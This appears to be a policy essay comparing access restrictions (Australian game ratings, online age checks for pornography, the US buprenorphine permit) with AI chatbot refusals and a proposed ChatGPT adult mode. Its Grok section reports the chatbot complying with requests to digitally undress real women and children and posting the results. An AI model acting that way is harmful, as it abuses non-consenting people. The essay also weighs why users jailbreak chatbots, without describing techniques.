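A restrictive label might also make children want a game more. Sales of *Mortal Kombat* don't show whether this happens, because Sega's version had both the age label and the blood. Marije Nije Bijvank, Elly Konijn and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2009 study in *Pediatrics* by inventing the games. They showed 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of 12 games, half of them violent. The descriptions carried either a violence label or an age label from the European PEGI system, from 7+ to 18+. The children then rated how much they wanted to play each game.

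The children found games more attractive when the label showed a higher age. Konijn told Reuters Health, in a report carried by Fox News, that this was true even of boys and girls aged 7 and 8. Violence labels also made games more attractive. That effect was particularly strong in boys, according to HealthDay, and children who tended to defy rules were also more drawn to these games.

This is decent evidence that labels affect what children say they want, but much weaker evidence about what they end up playing. The children had no money to spend and no friends who had already tried the game, and either might matter more than a label. The study also left out age checks in shops. If shops stop 87% of children and each child tries only once, a label would have to increase the number of attempts nearly eightfold to cancel out the check. A label without a check is harder to defend, since it could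 make the game more attractive to the children it is meant to protect.

### Australia before 2013

Australian video game ratings have legal force. The federal Classification Board assigns them, and the states and territories enforce them. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to a 2012 Senate inquiry sets out the old scale for games, which went from G through PG and M to MA15+, for games unsuitable for children under 15. Films also had an R18+ category, but games did not, so the Board was supposed to rate any game suitable only for adults as Refused Classification. Nobody may sell, hire out, advertise or import a refused game. Customs officers can seize copies at the border, and importers can be fined up to A$110,000.

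The Board refused the role-playing game *Fallout 3* because of its realistic depictions of drug use. After minor edits, the game went on sale at MA15+, although Britain, New Zealand and much of Europe restricted even the edited version to adults. Buchholz gave two more examples in *I rise to speak on the Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games)*, a speech to the federal parliament in favour of reform. Rockstar toned down sex acts and blood splatter to get a *Grand Theft Auto* game into MA15+. *The House of the Dead: Overkill*, a shooting game with extreme gore and almost constant swearing, was also available to 15-year-olds in Australia but restricted to adults overseas.

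Buchholz thought outright bans were rare and most adult games were rated MA15+, usually without edits. Fletcher (2012), another member of parliament, made much the same point. Both were arguing for the bill and neither gave a count, but an official confirmed to the Senate inquiry that Australia had rated some games MA15+ that other countries restricted to adults.

The official explained that the Board was applying Australia's guidelines for MA15+, and that other countries might have stricter limits for games that are not restricted to adults. Some of the mismatch could have existed even with an adult category. But the official also expected that some games already on sale would be more likely to get an adult rating under the new guidelines, which suggests that the missing category accounted for part of the mismatch.

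*Fallout 3* is the clearest case, because the missing category harmed both adults, who could not buy the original version, and 15-year-olds, who could buy a game that other countries kept from them. The Board could not approve anything for adults that it wasn't also prepared to give to 15-year-olds, so it had to either ban a borderline game or let teenagers buy it. An AI company that can only answer everyone or refuse everyone has the same problem with a borderline question about toxicology.

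Bans also failed to keep the material out of Australia. In the government's public consultation, the Australian Catholic Bishops Conference said it would prefer to have no R18+ material in the country, but it supported the new category because such material was "currently available despite its illegality", as PC Invasion reported. This admission is more convincing because the bishops had reason to want the ban to work, but it does not show how many people imported or copied banned games.

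### The campaign for R18+

The consultation opened in December 2009. The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues* reports a final count of 58,437 valid submissions, 98% of which supported an adult category. The respondents were not representative of the country. GameSpot's *98.2% of Australians support R18+ rating* reports that 34,938 submissions in the preliminary count came through an in-store promotion by the retailer EB Games. Grow Up Australia, a campaign group, organised at least 16,000 more. Together, the two campaigns supplied about 85% of the preliminary total. A 2010 telephone poll of 2,226 people, in which 80% supported an adult category, is better evidence of what Australians thought.

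Public support was not enough to create an R18+ category for games, because the classification code and guidelines could change only if the federal government and every state and territory agreed. In July 2011 all the responsible ministers supported the category in principle except the one from New South Wales, who abstained. New South Wales added its support in August. Parliament passed the law in 2012, and the category took effect on 1 January 2013.

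People who supported the category wanted different things from it. The Australian Christian Lobby welcomed moving the strongest MA15+ games into an adult tier, but opposed letting in anything more violent or explicit than shops already sold. Electronic Frontiers Australia, which campaigns for digital rights, warned that simply relabelling MA15+ games as R18+ would defeat the purpose. Moving existing games up a tier protects children but gives adults nothing new. Ministers decided to make MA15+ stricter for games than for films, and an official expected some refused games to qualify for R18+. But ministers also made R18+ stricter for games than for films on everything except language.

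### What Australia still refuses

Under the new category, games were no longer refused just because they were unsuitable for minors. Games remained banned for players of all ages if they offended against generally accepted community standards, depicted child abuse, promoted or instructed in crime or violence, or linked drug use to incentives or rewards.

This last rule is especially hard on games, because most things a player can pick up are meant to provide some advantage. Jolly's *Media statement—Classification of the game Rimworld* explained that the Board applied it in February 2022 to *RimWorld*, a game about running a colony in space. Papers released by the Department of Infrastructure show that several other countries had restricted the game to adults, while the United States had rated it M and New Zealand had rated it PG. Australia's Classification Review Board later overturned the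 ban and rated the game R18+.

In 2026 the Classification Board refused to classify *Halloween: The Game*, in which players can control the masked killer Michael Myers. The Board's *Statement on Halloween* attributes the decision to an illicit drug in the game that provides "a gameplay advantage to the player". The developer, IllFonic, pointed out that the murders had not been the problem. It also said the decision would prevent it from selling the game in New Zealand (Parreno, 2026, *Australia Bans Halloween*).

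This was only the second game the Board had banned that year, according to *Censorship News & Updates* (2026), a website that tracks Australian censorship. Over the same period, the automated questionnaire for downloads had refused nearly 500. The questionnaire is also not very consistent. It rated the *Halloween* pre-order content R18+ on 2 July and refused a second submission on 15 July. On 19 August, five days after the Board confirmed its ban, it gave an R18+ to a deluxe edition containing the banned game. By the next day, the entry had disappeared from the national database.

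## Age checks for sexual content, on websites and in chatbots

Clerks in Britain's licensed R18 shops could look at customers and ask for identification, but until recently most pornography websites let in anyone who clicked a button claiming to be 18. Since 2023, Britain and half of the American states have required stronger proof of age. Researchers have found that many adults respond by going to other sites or getting around the restriction. OpenAI planned to use age checks to offer erotica to adults in ChatGPT, but repeatedly postponed the feature.

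### How an online age check works

Most sites leave the check to an outside company, called an age verification provider. According to *Age Assurance Online*, a technical review for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), the provider usually learns who the visitor is, or at least sees their face, and knows which site they want to enter. The site learns only whether the visitor is old enough. Nothing technical stops the two companies from matching their records, so the visitor has to trust both.

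| Check | What the visitor does | What the provider learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document scan | Photographs an identity document, often with a selfie to match | Name, date of birth, face | Many people have no government ID |
| Face estimate | Takes a selfie, from which software guesses an age | Face | Unreliable near the age limit |
| Bank, card or phone record | Lets a bank, card issuer or phone network vouch for them | An account or number that leads to a name | A child can borrow a parent's card or phone |
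| Email estimate | Gives an email address, which the provider looks up in other companies' records | Email address | A child can use someone else's address |
| Reusable proof | Presents a credential from an earlier check | Depends on the design, at best only that the visitor is old enough | Few people use one |

The most private reusable proofs of age use zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A phone can prove that its owner is over 18 without giving a name or birthday. If the system is well designed, nobody can link one visit to the next, even with help from the credential's issuer. If people use such credentials mainly for pornography, the issuer may still guess why someone wanted one.

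Visitors mostly choose to have their age estimated from their face. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, found in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that this method accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography sites it examined. Reusable identity services accounted for 2%, and one company dropped them after a week because visitors gave up partway through.

### How far off face estimates are

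The American standards agency, NIST, runs a continuing public test of age-estimation software. Its main measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age. In 2014 the best program had an error of 4.3 years. By October 2024 a program from Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, had the best result for children aged 13 to 16, with an error of 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

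An age estimate that is off by two years on average is good enough for a 40-year-old, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Many sites therefore set a "challenge age", often 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for a second proof of age. This protects minors, but adults who look younger than the challenge age must show a document or lose access.

The results also vary widely between programs. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, cites NIST results in which up to 28% of 14- to 17-year-olds passed as 25 or older, depending on their sex, the type of image and the software's maker. It also reports that programs placed only 33% to 62% of 18-year-olds within three years of their true age. CCIA was arguing against age checks for apps and quoted the worst cases, so 28% is higher than the typical rate. But a site that picks a poor program could let in a quarter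 of 14- to 17-year-olds even with a challenge age of 25.

Better software would not remove all of these errors, and some minors don't need to fool the software because an adult helps them get in. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no system could keep out every minor without also blocking many adults.

### What can happen to the documents

In October 2025, attackers obtained about 70,000 government IDs that people had submitted to the chat service Discord to appeal decisions about their age. *Age Verification Without Surveillance*, a web page critical of current checks, cites this leak and the €950,000 fine that Spain's data protection authority imposed on Yoti in March 2026. The fine was partly for keeping identity documents from failed checks for up to two years and using them to train Yoti's fraud-detection software.

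Discord's users had sent their documents to appeal earlier decisions about their age. The people most exposed were therefore those whose age the system had got wrong, or who believed it had. A company that uses face estimates to avoid collecting documents still collects them from everyone who appeals.

### The American laws

Louisiana's age-check law, the first, took effect in January 2023. Liu and Scheffler (2026) report in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* that 25 states had active laws by January 2026. Texas's law, House Bill 1181, applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*.

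The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the pornography industry, sued Texas. A federal judge ruled against the law, partly because there were less restrictive ways to protect children, but the appeals court upheld the age checks. The Supreme Court also upheld them, by six votes to three, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025.

The case depended on how much justification a state needs to burden adults. In 2004 the Court found that a federal law against sexual material online was probably unconstitutional because it burdened adults too much. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the Court used a less strict test for Texas, called intermediate scrutiny. A law passes this test if it serves an important public interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. The majority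 held that the Texas law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had asked the Court for a narrower ruling. In *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025), EPIC complained that the decision gives legislatures too little reason to require checks that protect privacy.

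In most of the states with these laws, none of the three most popular sites checked ages as the laws intended. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone there, including adults. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and carried on without checks. Much of what the American studies measure is therefore how people respond to a refusal, not to an age-verified tier.

### The British law

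Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography services to use "highly effective" age checks. The requirement took effect in January 2025 for companies that publish their own material and in July 2025 for sites where users upload it. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, judges a method by its accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It lists seven methods that can qualify, including estimating age from a face, scanning identity documents and checking credit cards, but ticking a box to confirm one's age does not qualify.

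Users completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The total covers social media, dating and other services as well as pornography. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks and another 10 had blocked British visitors. All of the top 10 had checks, but at most a quarter of sites with little traffic did.

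Small sites have reason to avoid adding age checks, because checks cost money and drive away visitors. By July 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 services, 73% of which then added checks or blocked British users. It had also fined seven companies, and the largest fine was £1.35 million. Ofcom estimates that British users visit about 20,000 pornography services, which is too many to investigate one by one at this pace.

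### What adults did

In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) studied Americans' Google searches after the state laws passed. For each state with a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without one, to estimate what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large site that ignored the laws had risen by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else, had risen by 23.6%.

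The researchers fixed their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many different assumptions, which makes the direction of these changes convincing. The percentages are less informative about how much pornography people watched, because they measure searches rather than visits to sites. A 48.1% rise from a low base can also represent fewer searches than a 51% fall from a high one. Google estimates a user's state from their internet connection, so VPN users may show up in the wrong state.

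Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems by using a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices recorded the sites they visited, even when they used a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with those in states where it had not, before and after each shutdown. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 biggest adult sites, about 50 had been on sites that ignored the laws, and these were unaffected. Another 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, 10 moved to unrestricted ones, and 10 stopped.

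Of the time people had spent on the sites that restricted access, 59% continued there, 21% moved elsewhere and 21% disappeared. Brown and colleagues attribute the 59% to VPNs. They inferred VPN use from visits that should have been impossible and did not observe it directly. The panel also missed private browsing and consisted mostly of desktop computers, though most people watch pornography on phones, so the split may be different in the wider population. Still, it is the best available estimate of what adults do when a large supplier refuses them and getting around the refusal is easy.

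In Britain, where the big sites offered a check, traffic also fell sharply. Pornhub claimed to have lost 77% of its British visitors. The BBC could not confirm that figure, but Google searches for the site had fallen by almost half (*Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*). Ofcom examined estimated traffic to 58 pornography services and found a steep drop at those that had introduced checks in July 2025. Average traffic to the 17 that had never introduced checks stayed about level, but 10 of them grew. One went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

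Some of the missing visitors probably kept visiting through a VPN. Jain reports in *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* that, by Ofcom's figures, daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the July deadline to 1.5 million in mid-August, then settled at around 900,000 in November. These figures come from a company that tracks mobile apps, and they do not show what people used VPNs for.

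None of this separates adults who refused to prove their age from minors who could not. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested only adults. They recruited 1,635 Americans for what looked like a study of R-rated romantic film clips, and told them to prove their age first through AgeGuardian, a company the researchers had invented. No photographs left the participants' devices. The researchers randomly assigned each person one kind of check.

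| Check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Email estimate | 86% |
| Face estimate | 51% |
| Government ID | 23% |
| Government ID, with a promise to delete the data | 27% |
| Government ID, with a live face match | 18% |

The promise to delete the data made no statistically significant difference. *User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification* (Cranor, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a talk on the same experiment, quotes participants who did not trust any private company with their documents, or who did not want their ID tied to what they watched. These worries are reasonable after the Discord leak, and an on-screen promise does little to settle them.

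The experiment probably understates how many people would verify for something they wanted badly, since participants who left missed only a few film clips. Most participants came from advertisements on Reddit, whose users may be unusually careful about privacy. But reports from real sites show even larger losses. Rescorla and colleagues cite industry figures in which fewer than 10% of visitors completed a check, and Pornhub's traffic fell 80% in Louisiana, where the site did offer one. The industry was fighting these laws and had an incentive to publish its worst numbers, and some of the visitors it lost were minors. Even so, it is hard to call a burden incidental when it turns away half or three-quarters of the adults who meet it.

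The earlier cost model assumed that a verified tier would admit 60% of honest users. If the tier admitted only 23%, the share who completed the plain ID check, its net benefit would fall from +494 to about +128, even if it kept out malicious users just as well.

### What minors did

The American browsing panel contained no minors, and Brown and colleagues call their indirect evidence on minors inconclusive. Adults aged 18 to 24, who may resemble teenagers, were less likely to stop watching than those aged 25 to 44. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which could mean that some children had stopped.

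Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 in Britain between October 2025 and March 2026, after age checks had come in. In a month, 54 of the children (8%) visited at least one pornography site. About half of those visited only sites with checks, and the other half, 4% of all the children, also visited a site without any. About 65% of visits lasted under ten seconds and another 22% under thirty, which suggests that children met a barrier and left.

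Many of the children then tried another site. One 14-year-old boy spent an evening moving among 21 sites and searched Google for a "video for age verification", apparently hoping to fool a face check. Of the 257 pornography sites that the children visited, 121 had no barrier.

Ofcom had changed its tracking method since an earlier round, so it could not compare all the children before and after the law. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites overall. One 14-year-old went from 26 minutes on Pornhub alone to an hour across 25 sites, with nearly half that time on a single site that had no check. Five children are too few to establish a trend, though their behaviour fits Ofcom's conclusion that the checks work on individual sites but not yet across the whole market.

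The study leaves out those aged 15 to 17, the age group most likely to look for pornography. Evidence about them from dating services is discouraging, since around one in ten spent time in December 2025 on services whose checks should have kept them out. The study could also miss activity on iPhones when a child turned on a VPN, because this switched off the tracking. In a separate survey, 5% of children admitted using a VPN to reach content or features for older people, and others may have done so without admitting it.

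The checks therefore seem to deter young children who are curious but not determined. There is little good evidence about their effect on older teenagers, but strong evidence that they have drawbacks for adults.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, had since reduced the most serious risks, and wanted to treat adults like adults. In December the company postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

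The plan relied on age prediction, which OpenAI began using widely in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active to estimate whether the user is under 18. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by taking a selfie or showing an ID.

Age prediction means most adults don't have to prove their age, which avoids the low completion rates in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but it is a weak form of verification. Rescorla and colleagues think behaviour works better as a backup check, because a company knows nothing about a new user's habits. Ofcom leaves such systems off its list of highly effective methods and found that some social media companies using them may have missed large numbers of children.

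OpenAI postponed the launch again in March 2026. That month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's wellbeing advisers had objected to the plan. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access. According to the newspaper, the age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults.

*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reports that as of September 2026 OpenAI had no launch date for an adult content option, and the existing restrictions still applied to adults who asked for erotica. Meanwhile, the company had used age prediction to build a stricter tier for younger users. ChatGPT for Teens, which began rolling out in August, avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. Constantin (2026) reports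 in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI automatically puts users in this tier if it detects that they are under 18.

In October the campaign group Common Sense Media tested the new version and rated it an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the group found failures in five key areas and concluded that the promised protections did not work as described. Teenagers can therefore lose protection when age prediction mistakes them for adults, or when it identifies them correctly but the teen version still gives them something it shouldn't.

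The age-check laws might not have forced OpenAI to do better. A general chatbot that writes an occasional sex scene probably falls well short of Texas's threshold of one-third sexual material, and Britain's Act expressly excludes text-only material from its definition of pornography. OpenAI's own standards would therefore mostly have governed written erotica in ChatGPT. Much more of the law applies to chatbots that produce explicit images.

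### Grok's paywall

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside the social network X. Around the start of 2026, X users asked it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image functions on its social network to paying subscribers. The company already held subscribers' names and payment details, so payment served as a rough identity check. Grok's separate app and website still let people make images without paying.

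Officials rejected this almost at once. The British prime minister's office said the change merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The European Commission said it did not want to see such images, with or without a subscription. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open.

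Payment can help verify age. In Britain, Ofcom accepts credit card checks as evidence of age for pornography sites. A name on file also helps the police find someone who breaks the law. But the woman in the photograph had not consented, and she was no better off if the person who undressed her was an adult with a valid card. The request was harmful whoever made it, so xAI needed to refuse it.

### Would an adult mode reduce jailbreaking?

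Written erotica about invented adults is a much better candidate for an access tier, because the main objection to it is that a minor might be reading. An adult who can get it by asking has no reason to jailbreak the model for it. How much a tier would reduce jailbreaking overall depends on how many people do it for this purpose, which surveys of their motives can help estimate.

The American blocks support part of this argument. When Pornhub blocked its users, only about a fifth of the time they had spent there and on similar sites disappeared. Most of it continued through a workaround, so refusal evidently does not remove adults' demand for sexual material. But a chatbot's refusal is harder to get around. A jailbreak takes some skill and may stop working when the company updates its model, whereas a VPN is easy to install and gives access to exactly the same website. People whom ChatGPT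 refuses are therefore probably less likely to persist than Pornhub's users were, and more likely to move to a chatbot with looser rules.

How much an adult mode would help also depends on the age check. If it required a government ID, and people behaved as they did in Lin and colleagues' experiment, about three-quarters of the adults who wanted erotica would not complete the check and would have the same reasons to jailbreak as before. Age prediction is more lenient, so it would admit far more of these adults, but it would also admit some minors. An error rate of 12% is close to the 13% of children who managed to buy an M-rated game in American shops in 2012, but ChatGPT has far more young users than any shop has young customers.

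Refusing everyone does not keep sexual material from those minors either, because a teenager whom ChatGPT refuses can still find one of the many pornography sites that don't check ages. The extra harm from an adult mode is therefore smaller than the error rate suggests. It isn't zero, because the mode would also reach some children who use ChatGPT for homework and would never have looked for a pornography site.

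Dependent users are a harder problem for the tier's supporters, because a lonely adult who is growing attached to a chatbot passes an age check as easily as any other adult. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study gives OpenAI's advisers some support, but it was not about erotica and does not show that sexual conversations would make these problems worse.

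An adult mode would also reach many people who had never tried a jailbreak. People who would otherwise have jailbroken ChatGPT could ask for sexual content directly, and little else may change for them. Adults who would have accepted a refusal would gain a new kind of conversation, which they might enjoy or come to depend on. If this second group is much larger, the decision to offer the mode depends far more on how it affects these users than on how many jailbreaks it prevents. OpenAI could learn something about both by opening the mode to a limited group of adults with verified IDs, then tracking their attempts at sexual jailbreaks and how heavily they came to use the chatbot.

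## The US permit to prescribe buprenorphine

From 2000 until the end of 2022, American doctors needed a special permit to treat opioid addiction with buprenorphine. Few obtained it, and many people got the drug illegally. A person addicted to heroin or fentanyl who can't get buprenorphine may spend the day sick from withdrawal or go back to the drug they were trying to quit, which is more serious than the loss of entertainment when an adult gives up at an age check. When Congress abolished the permit, more doctors began prescribing buprenorphine, but the number of patients hardly changed.

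### A treatment that people can misuse

Buprenorphine attaches to the same receptors in the brain as heroin and fentanyl but activates them only partly. *Impact of Decriminalizing Buprenorphine Diversion* (McKenna, 2026), a review for the R Street Institute think tank, explains why this makes the drug useful. Buprenorphine blocks cravings and can push other opioids off the receptors. Beyond a certain dose, taking more has no further effect, so it is less likely than heroin to get someone high or stop their breathing. One dose lasts 24 to 36 hours, so people avoid the cycle of rush and withdrawal that heroin users go through several times a day.

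Buprenorphine is still an opioid. Johnson and Richert (2019) point out in *Non-prescribed use of methadone and buprenorphine prior to opioid substitution treatment* that people can become dependent on it, that some inject or snort it, and that it has contributed to many deaths, mainly in combination with sedatives and alcohol. Manufacturers sell a version that includes naloxone, which makes injecting it unpleasant, but patients can still sell it or give it to friends.

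### The X-waiver

The Drug Addiction Treatment Act of 2000 let doctors prescribe buprenorphine for addiction if they completed eight hours of training and got a waiver, soon called the X-waiver, from the Drug Enforcement Administration. Each doctor could treat at most 30 patients at a time. *Barriers and facilitators to prescribing buprenorphine for treating opioid use disorder* describes these conditions as a compromise between widening access to treatment and preventing overprescribing and misuse.

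Over the next two decades the government loosened the rules several times, as *At a Crossroads* recounts:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Doctors could treat up to 100 patients after their first year |
| 2016 | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could apply, after 24 hours of training |
| 2016 | The highest cap rose to 275 patients |
| 2021 | Clinicians with 30 patients or fewer no longer needed the training |

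Whether a doctor needed the permit depended on the patient's diagnosis. Han, Jones and colleagues (2021) note in *Trends in and Characteristics of Buprenorphine Misuse Among Adults in the US* that doctors never needed a permit to prescribe buprenorphine for pain. A doctor without one could prescribe the drug to a patient with severe chronic pain but not to a patient trying to stop using heroin. If the purpose was to keep a risky drug off the street, it was strange to exempt pain prescriptions, because pain patients can sell their tablets too.

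The number of clinicians with a waiver grew from about 17,000 in 2009 to 68,000 in 2018, but they remained a small share of the profession. Just before the waiver was abolished, 6% of physicians, 9% of nurse practitioners and 5% of physician assistants held one, according to *Changes in Buprenorphine Prescribing in Community Health Centers*. They were also spread thinly, and *Buprenorphine Maintenance for Opioid Dependence in Public Sector Healthcare* reports that in 2011 only 7% of American counties had 20 or more providers.

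Many clinicians who held the permit barely used it. Recovery Research Institute's *Using Opioid Use Disorder Medication Without a Prescription* reports that 73% of doctors with the permit were on the lowest cap, 30 patients, and many of them treated fewer than that. The cap did not limit how many patients these doctors treated. The eight-hour training may not have been the main obstacle either, since many physicians complained that it was too short to prepare them.

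The 2021 exemption provided early evidence of the effect of dropping a requirement. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* followed communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio until May 2022. The number of patients did not change immediately in any of the four states. By the end, the Massachusetts communities had 66 more patients (1.7%) than their earlier trend predicted, while those in the other three states had no increase.

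### Why people used diverted buprenorphine

Many people took buprenorphine without a prescription, and researchers have asked them why. Their reasons are the closest measured parallel to those of honest users who jailbreak an AI assistant after it refuses them.

*Understanding the use of diverted buprenorphine* (Cicero, Ellis and Chilcoat, 2018) reports a 2016 online survey of 303 Americans with opioid addiction. Of these, 175 (58%) had used diverted buprenorphine, including 65 who had never had a prescription for it. Two-thirds of those who had used it said they wanted to stay off other drugs, and about half said they wanted to wean themselves off drugs altogether (respondents could give several reasons). Only 4% named buprenorphine as their drug of choice.

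For Johnson and Richert's study, researchers and specially trained patients interviewed 411 people at 11 Swedish addiction clinics in 2012. Four in five had used buprenorphine outside treatment. The five cities in the study had few treatment places, and their clinics discharged patients who relapsed repeatedly. About 42% of those who had used the drug illicitly said they had been treating themselves, taking it regularly in place of heroin as a clinic patient would.

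Both studies recruited people who were in treatment or looking for it. They would have missed almost everyone who took buprenorphine recreationally and never wanted help, so both probably overstate how often people take it as medicine. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using a general-population survey of 214,505 adults between 2015 and 2019. They estimated that 2.4 million American adults used buprenorphine in 2019 and that 0.7 million of them misused it. But their definition of misuse also included patients who took more of their own prescription than the doctor ordered.

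| Study | People asked | Reasons counted | To avoid withdrawal | To get high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero and colleagues | 175 American users of diverted buprenorphine | Any reason, ever | 79% | 52% |
| Johnson and Richert | 330 Swedish patients who had used it outside treatment | Any reason, ever | 84.5% | 31.2% |
| Han and colleagues, people with opioid addiction | 233 Americans who misused it | Main reason, latest occasion | Not an option | 9.4% |
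| Han and colleagues, people without it | 213 Americans who misused it | Main reason, latest occasion | Not an option | 18.1% |

Much of the gap between 52% and 9.4% probably comes from differences in the questions. A person who once took buprenorphine to get high and then used it for years to prevent withdrawal counts towards the 52%, but probably not towards the 9.4%. The lifetime figures show how many people have ever used the drug to get high, while the others come closer to showing how much of the misuse has that purpose.

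The national survey is also limited because it did not offer withdrawal as a possible reason. Among people with opioid addiction, the most common main reason was "because I am hooked" (27.3%), followed by relieving physical pain (20.5%). Han and colleagues interpret "hooked" as self-treatment of cravings and withdrawal. This is plausible, but the phrase could equally describe addiction to buprenorphine itself. The survey also left out prisoners and homeless people living outside shelters, who may use the drug differently.

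The American online survey has other weaknesses. Recovery Research Institute points out that the survey's 303 respondents came from a pool of 21,087 and had agreed to give up their anonymity, so they may not be typical even of people seeking treatment. One of the survey's three authors, Chilcoat, worked for Indivior, a company that sells buprenorphine and would benefit if doctors prescribed more of it. But the main result does not depend on this survey alone. *Buprenorphine in the United States*, a review of 17 American studies, also found that most people who used the drug illicitly were trying to manage withdrawal or stay off other opioids, and fewer were trying to get high.

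These motives overlap, so they do not separate patients from abusers. In the American survey, 79% had used diverted buprenorphine to prevent withdrawal and 52% to get high, so at least 31% had done both at some time. A check of identity or diagnosis would give these people access for both purposes.

### How much of this was due to the permit

People who take diverted buprenorphine for medical reasons have not necessarily tried and failed to get it from a doctor. In the American survey, 33% of those who had used diverted buprenorphine reported trouble finding a doctor or obtaining the drug. Some of the rest may never have looked for a doctor, and others may have found it easier to get tablets from a friend.

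The survey also found that 81% would prefer a prescription. The abstract is unclear about whether this figure covers everyone who had used diverted buprenorphine or only the third who had trouble getting it. The Recovery Research Institute takes it to mean everyone. If it covers only that third, then about 27% of those who had used the drug illicitly both had trouble with access and would have preferred a prescription. That would be much weaker evidence that easier access would end diversion.

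*How Motivations for Using Buprenorphine Products Differ From Using Opioid Analgesics*, which examined online discussions among recreational drug users, warns against blaming all use outside treatment on poor access. People mentioned getting high fairly often, which is unsurprising on recreational forums, and their posts did not reliably show where they had got the drug. Still, the warning is consistent with the two-thirds who reported no trouble.

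Much of the diverted buprenorphine came from patients. In Sweden, 70% of those who had obtained the drug illicitly had got some from a patient in treatment. In the American survey, a third of people who had ever had a prescription had given away, sold or traded some of it. McKenna cites a far lower estimate, that about 30 of every 100,000 buprenorphine prescriptions are diverted. The estimates measure different things, and the lower one may include only detected cases, which would make it a poor measure of how often patients quietly share tablets.

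When patients share their medication this way, it is hard to judge a permit by how carefully it selects people. Johnson and Richert describe a custom among drug users that it is wrong to leave a friend in withdrawal without help. A patient who follows this custom breaks the rules to help someone the system has excluded, and a stricter permit excludes more people like that friend.

Diversion could also do harm. Forensic examiners in Sweden found methadone or buprenorphine in 9 bodies in 1998 and 201 in 2013, during a large expansion of treatment. One study of such deaths there found that only 20% of the dead had a prescription for these drugs. The figures combine buprenorphine with methadone, which lacks buprenorphine's ceiling on its effects, and finding a drug in a body does not prove that it caused the death. Even so, they are a reason not to treat all diversion as harmless self-help.

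In 2021 Vermont removed criminal penalties for adults aged 21 and over who held up to about two weeks' supply of buprenorphine without a prescription. McKenna reports that researchers later surveyed 474 people who had recently used illicit opioids or received treatment. Four in five supported the change, but only 28% had heard of it. Of those, 4% said it led them to take more diverted buprenorphine. The law had no measurable effect on overdose deaths across the state. It seems to have made little difference to people who were already using diverted buprenorphine.

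A permit can therefore be so burdensome that people with a legitimate need get the drug illicitly. The surveys support this for a substantial minority of illicit users, but they cannot separate the permit's effect from that of cost, distance or a doctor's reluctance. Abolishing the permit offered a way to test its effect.

### What happened when the permit went

Congress abolished the X-waiver in December 2022. Any clinician licensed to prescribe controlled drugs of buprenorphine's class could then prescribe it for addiction, with no special cap on patients. Congress kept a training requirement but extended it to everyone who registers to prescribe controlled drugs. Since 2023, they have had to complete eight hours of addiction training once, whether or not they plan to treat addiction.

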